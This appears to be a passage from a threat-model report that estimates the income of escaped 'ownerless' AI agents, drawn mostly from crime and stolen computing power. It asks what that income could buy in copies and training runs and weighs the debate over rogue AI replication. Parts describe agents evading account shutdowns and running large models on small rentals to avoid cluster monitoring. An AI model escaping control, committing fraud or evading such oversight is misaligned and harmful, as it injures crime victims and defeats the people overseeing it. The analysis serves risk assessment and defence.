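For scattered copies, the middle case assumes that a rental account lasts 13 weeks on average, that the agents lose two weeks' prepaid rent when it closes, and that providers willing to take an unknown customer charge a fifth more than the usual price. The low case assumes that accounts last four weeks, that the agents lose one week's rent each time an account closes, and that providers charge double the usual price. None of these shares applies to an order larger than the number of free chips, because paying more can't quickly increase the supply.

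The middle case for a cluster assumes double the usual price and a one-in-five chance of getting the chips and keeping them until the run ends. In the high case, a cooperating company signs the lease and the chance is four in five, but the agents then depend on that company. The low case is zero because every provider with enough linked chips might refuse.

Dividing $100 million by a rent of $2.82 an hour gives about 4,000 H100s for a year. The middle case reduces this to about 2,800 for scattered copies. The 10% for a cluster is an average of a few successes and many failures, so $100 million doesn't reliably buy $10 million worth of training. A run priced at $21 million would cost agents $42 million at double the rent, and they would still have only a one-in-five chance of finishing it.

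## Comparing earnings with costs

In the middle case, ownerless agents would have about $280 million a year to spend on computing power, enough to keep tens of thousands of copies of a strong open-weight model running. But that is slightly less than the lowest estimate of the cost of developing a near-frontier model, and about 1% of what OpenAI or Anthropic now spends a year on R&D compute.

### The combined estimate

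The budget adds income from crime, profit from freelance work and the value of stolen computing power:

budget = (present criminal total × growth factor × capture share × net fraction) + freelance profit + stolen computing power

| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present criminal total, without payment fraud | $17 billion | $40 billion | $102 billion |
| × growth factor | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
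| × capture share | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| = agents' gross takings | $11.9 million | $520 million | $45.9 billion |
| × net fraction | 16% | 52% | 84% |
| = net profit from crime | $1.9 million | $270 million | $38.6 billion |
| + freelance profit | $0.02 million | $2.4 million | $71 million |
| + stolen computing power | $1.1 million | $7.4 million | $44 million |
| = budget | $3.0 million | $280 million | $38.7 billion |

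The amounts for freelance work and stolen computing power are the yearly totals estimated earlier.

Crime supplies more than 95% of the middle budget. The share of criminal income that agents are assumed to keep after costs is based on ransomware, but most of that income comes from investment scams and business email fraud, where laundering probably costs more. If agents kept only 30% of their takings, the middle budget would be $166 million.

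The table also leaves out the Binance theft of October 2026. Adding the $6.36 billion stolen would raise the middle total from $40 billion to about $46.4 billion and the budget to $323 million, but it would also mean assuming that a $6 billion exchange theft happens every year.

The low and high cases exaggerate the range because they set every input to its worst or best value at once. If the four inputs for crime are independent, an analyst can combine their ranges by squaring the logarithm of each input's ratio to its middle value, adding the squares and taking the square root. This puts the net profit from crime between about $17 million and $4.5 billion. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the inputs aren't fully independent. Models good enough to win a larger share of crime would probably also increase the total.

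### What each budget buys

An H100 rented all year at $2.35 an hour costs $20,586, so $1 million rents about 49 of them. The same money could instead run the copies in the table. The smaller number of copies is based on K2.6's API price of $1.51 an agent-hour, and the larger on V4 Pro's cost of $0.15 an agent-hour on a full B200 server. None of these figures includes a discount for access.

| Yearly budget | H100s rented all year | Or copies run all year | Most expensive purchase within reach |
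|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 49 | 76 to 760 | Running copies, and adapting a model to one trade |
| $10 million | 490 | 760 to 7,600 | A serious improvement to an open-weight model ($5 million to $12 million) |
| $100 million | 4,900 | 7,600 to 76,000 | Still adaptation. It would just cover the lowest estimate for developing a model like V4 Pro, which is probably no longer near-frontier |
| $1 billion | 49,000 | 76,000 to 760,000 | Training a near-frontier model of K3's size ($290 million to $680 million) |
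| $10 billion | 490,000 | 760,000 to 7.6 million | Several near-frontier models, but not keeping pace with a leading laboratory (about $25 billion) |

The middle budget of $280 million would rent about 13,600 H100s, but agents would get less than that. Of the budget, $5.3 million is rent saved by using stolen machines, so it is already computing power. The other $275 million is money, and the middle case for access assumes that it buys only 70% as much computing for scattered copies as it would at the usual price. That leaves 275 × 0.7 + 5.3 = $198 million worth of computing, enough for 15,000 copies at the API price or 150,000 on full servers.

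Training would be even harder to afford. A model of K3's size needs about $65 million for the final run and $225 million to $615 million for experiments and other research. At double the usual rent, the final run would cost $130 million. If the agents could do the research on scattered machines, where each dollar would buy 70% of the usual value, it would cost $320 million to $880 million. The total is $450 million to $1 billion, and the agents would still have only a one-in-five chance of keeping the cluster until the final run ends.

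In the high case, agents would run out of chips to rent before they ran out of money. Their $38.7 billion would rent 1.9 million H100s for a year, but the highest estimate of what a newcomer could rent at a given moment was 160,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $3.3 billion a year. A larger budget would help only over several years, as new data centres open.

### What other organisations spend

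The figures below for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI's 2024 spending come from Denain and Wu. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from a breakdown by Epoch AI that relies on company projections reported in the press. The 2026 figures are the earlier estimates, which leave out the cost of serving customers.

| | Per year | Multiple of the middle budget |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, R&D compute to September 2025 | $141 million | 0.5 |
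| Z.ai, R&D compute to June 2025 | $216 million | 0.8 |
| North Korea, spendable income from thefts, without Bybit and Binance | $460 million to $850 million | 1.6 to 3 |
| Anthropic, training in 2025 | $4.1 billion | 15 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 18 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute in 2026 | $25 billion | 89 |
| Anthropic, R&D compute at its late-2026 rate | $26 billion | 93 |

The middle budget is larger than the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, but those figures are more than a year old and may be well below what the companies spend now. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, reports that Z.ai spent 1.145 billion yuan (about $159 million) on computing in the first half of 2025. Epoch's spending breakdown, cited earlier, lists $183 million for the same six months. Doubling these figures gives yearly spending of about $320 million to $370 million. If Z.ai's spending has since grown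 as fast as OpenAI's, which is a guess, it is now $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion a year, at least six times the middle budget.

Z.ai also paid for most of its computing with money from investors, who expected the company to grow. Its revenue in those six months was 191 million yuan, a sixth of its computing bill, and its net loss was 2.36 billion yuan. Ownerless agents would have no shares to sell, so they would have to earn the money for computing first.

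### When the number of copies grows

The budget above is for a single year. Agents could also spend their income on more copies, which would then earn more. An extra copy adds to profit as long as

income from one more agent-hour > cost of that agent-hour

Agents that put all their income into renting would keep growing beyond this point, because profits from the best opportunities would pay for copies that earn less than they cost. Their number would settle where

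yearly net income before computing costs = number of copies × yearly cost of one copy

The left side must be income before computing costs. In the middle case, agents spend $26 million on inference, which is 5% of their $520 million in gross takings. Adding this back to the $270 million net profit gives $296 million. One copy on a full server costs $0.15 × 8,760 ÷ 0.7 = $1,877 a year, including the access discount. If total income stayed at $296 million regardless of the number of copies, that number would settle at about 158,000, or about 16,000 at the API price.

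In practice, income would rise with the number of copies, but more and more slowly. LockBit's records suggest what the first copies might earn. Its affiliates averaged $33,000 each in 132 days, or about $91,000 a year, of which 57% would remain before computing costs. A simple formula that starts at that income of about $52,000 per copy and levels off at $296 million is:

total income = $296 million × copies ÷ (copies + 5,700)

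| Copies | Income before computing | Cost of computing | Left to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $44 million | $2 million | $42 million |
| 10,000 | $189 million | $19 million | $170 million |
| 24,000 | $239 million | $45 million | $194 million |
| 100,000 | $280 million | $188 million | $92 million |
| 152,000 | $285 million | $285 million | $0 |

At about 24,000 copies, one more copy earns roughly what it costs. Agents saving for a training run should stop there, because growing further would reduce the $194 million they have left over each year. At 152,000 copies, they would have nothing left to save. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that the same agents both grow as fast as possible and save for a model.

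A small group of agents with little starting money could run out before its first success, even if the average copy makes a large profit. Only 10 of the 54 LockBit affiliates who prepared an attack received a ransom in those four months. At that rate, a single copy would have an 81% chance of earning nothing in four months, and there would be a 13% chance that ten independent copies would all earn nothing.

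Competition could stop growth even sooner for agents that do honest work. If it drives the price of an hour's work down to $0.15, which is what an ordinary company pays for the computing, ownerless agents would lose money on every hour, because the access discount raises their cost to $0.21.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

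| Input changed | Budget at its low value | Budget at its high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture share (0.1% to 10%) | $37 million | $2.7 billion | 74 |
| Growth factor (0.7 to 4.5) | $155 million | $946 million | 6.1 |
| Present criminal total ($17 billion to $102 billion) | $125 million | $699 million | 5.6 |
| Net fraction (16% to 84%) | $93 million | $447 million | 4.8 |
| Freelance profit | $278 million | $349 million | 1.3 |
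| Stolen computing power | $274 million | $317 million | 1.2 |

The capture share matters far more than any other input, but it has the least evidence behind it. An analyst can avoid guessing it by calculating the share each purchase would require. With the other inputs at their middle values, each percentage point of capture share adds $270 million to the budget. To pay for a model of K3's size, with the higher costs of limited access, the agents would need to capture 1.6% to 3.7% of all criminal income. To match the R&D compute of one laboratory, OpenAI, they would need 92%.

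The number of copies also depends on the cost of an agent-hour, which varies tenfold between a full server and the API price and so matters more than any other input except the capture share. Chip rents have a smaller but direct effect. At the $8.50 an hour that Nebius now charges for a B200, a copy on a full server would cost $0.35 an hour, so the same money would run fewer than half as many copies. For training, access to a large cluster could matter more than the budget, because more money won't help if every provider with enough linked chips refuses.

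### Errors and how to spot them

| Error | Misleading figure | Better figure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross takings used as net profit | $520 million from crime | $270 million | The income equals what victims paid, with nothing subtracted for partners, laundering or seizures |
| Final run used as the cost of full development | $21 million for V4 Pro | $95 million to $220 million | The cost is one run's GPU-hours multiplied by the rent |
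| FLOP used as usable capacity | A botnet trains V4 Pro in 100 days | Nine years, if it can do so at all | The calculation uses peak speed and leaves out memory and connections |
| One record theft used as a yearly income | $7.4 billion for North Korea in 2026 | About $1 billion a year | Leaving out the largest theft removes most of the total |
| Last year's frontier used as today's | $216 million a year for Z.ai's R&D compute | $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion, if its spending kept growing | The income and the cost come from different years |

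Any one of these errors can change the conclusion. A model of K3's size needs $290 million to $680 million of R&D compute before the access discount. Gross takings of $520 million would seem to pay for one, but the net budget of $280 million is below the low end of that range.

Several errors together can make an estimate far too high. Dividing the $6.36 billion stolen from Binance by the $21 million cost of V4 Pro's final run suggests that agents could train 300 such models. Using the middle budget and the full cost of development instead gives one to three models a year, before allowing for the difficulty of renting a cluster.

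Old cost figures are the hardest error to notice because they may have been correct when published. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. A comparison should therefore date every figure and update the cost to the year the agents would have the money.

### The dispute over scale

People who debate this question are often arguing about different claims. Some writers expect agents with roughly human-level skills to support themselves and to be very hard to eliminate. Their argument depends on the price of an agent-hour, access to small servers and how quickly others shut the agents down. It doesn't require a large income. Even the low case, after its 60% access discount, leaves enough for 110 to 1,100 copies. Some people who hold this view don't expect agents to get even 5% of the world's AI chips.

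Small rentals could also be enough to run very large models. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5,000 GB, roughly the memory of eight H100 servers. To produce a token, each server passes only a small amount of intermediate data to the next. If that is 32 KB per token, an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 GB a second could carry the data for about 30,000 tokens a second. Watching only for large, closely connected clusters would therefore miss agents that run models without training them.

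Sceptics reply that criminal income is hard to stop, but payments for chips are much easier to block. More copies would also make the agents easier to find. In the example above, 152,000 copies would fill about 780 servers. If each server needed its own account and accounts lasted 13 weeks, the agents would have to open about 3,100 accounts a year, or eight or nine a day. This argument depends on how many chips are available to new customers, how strictly providers check them and how quickly accounts are shut down.

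In one online debate, Gedeon, who is worried about such agents, thought that identity checks at all computing providers could be feasible and would greatly slow the agents' first steps. Gedeon said a main point of disagreement was whether an agent "plateaus or goes exponential in terms of abilities and takeover goals", and was very unsure of the answer. The growth condition only partly answers this question. It implies that the number of copies levels off when the available income runs out, but the agents' abilities could still improve as developers release better open-weight models.

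The *Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, describes about 100,000 escaped AI systems in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Most earn money, many for the people who released them. As of late 2026, nobody has documented a self-supporting population of any size. The scenario's figure of 100,000 falls within the middle case's range of 15,000 to 150,000 copies, but only if the agents run a cheap model on full servers.

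A million copies would be much harder to pay for. With the access discount, they would cost $1.9 billion a year on full servers running V4 Pro and need about three times as many chips as a newcomer could rent in the middle case. The scenario's later agents use a much larger stolen model. If each copy cost as much to run as Claude Fable 5, a million would cost at least $40 billion a year, more than the budget in the high case. Ånestrand thought the model's size would limit the population to "a few million instances at most", which still looks too high for 2027.

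The sceptics have the stronger case on whether the agents could compete with the laboratories. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, 3.5 times the figure at the start of the year. The agents' middle budget is less than 0.3% of that. They could not make up the difference by copying either. Their gap in computing power would be about 90-fold, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for even a tenfold gap, because a follower still has to do its own training run while the leaders move on.

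If the laboratories slowed down, agents would have more time but still little chance of catching up through training. At $280 million a year, they would need 1.6 to 3.6 years to pay for one attempt at a model of K3's size, and the attempt would probably fail. Stealing a leading model would be faster, because they would pay only for inference. If the stolen model cost as much to run as Fable 5 ($5 to $9.50 an agent-hour), the middle budget would support about 2,400 to 4,500 copies.

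Being outspent wouldn't necessarily leave agents with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its example, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their chips each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years, but computing power outside them would grow about 12-fold. Other large companies would own many of those chips, so only some would be available to agents.

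Both sides can therefore be right. Suppose ownerless agents never held more than 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025, which most sceptics would consider a small share. That limit would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 1.4 million copies of V4 Pro. The agents would be far too weak to compete with the leading laboratories, but police and computing providers would still have a very large number of them to find.
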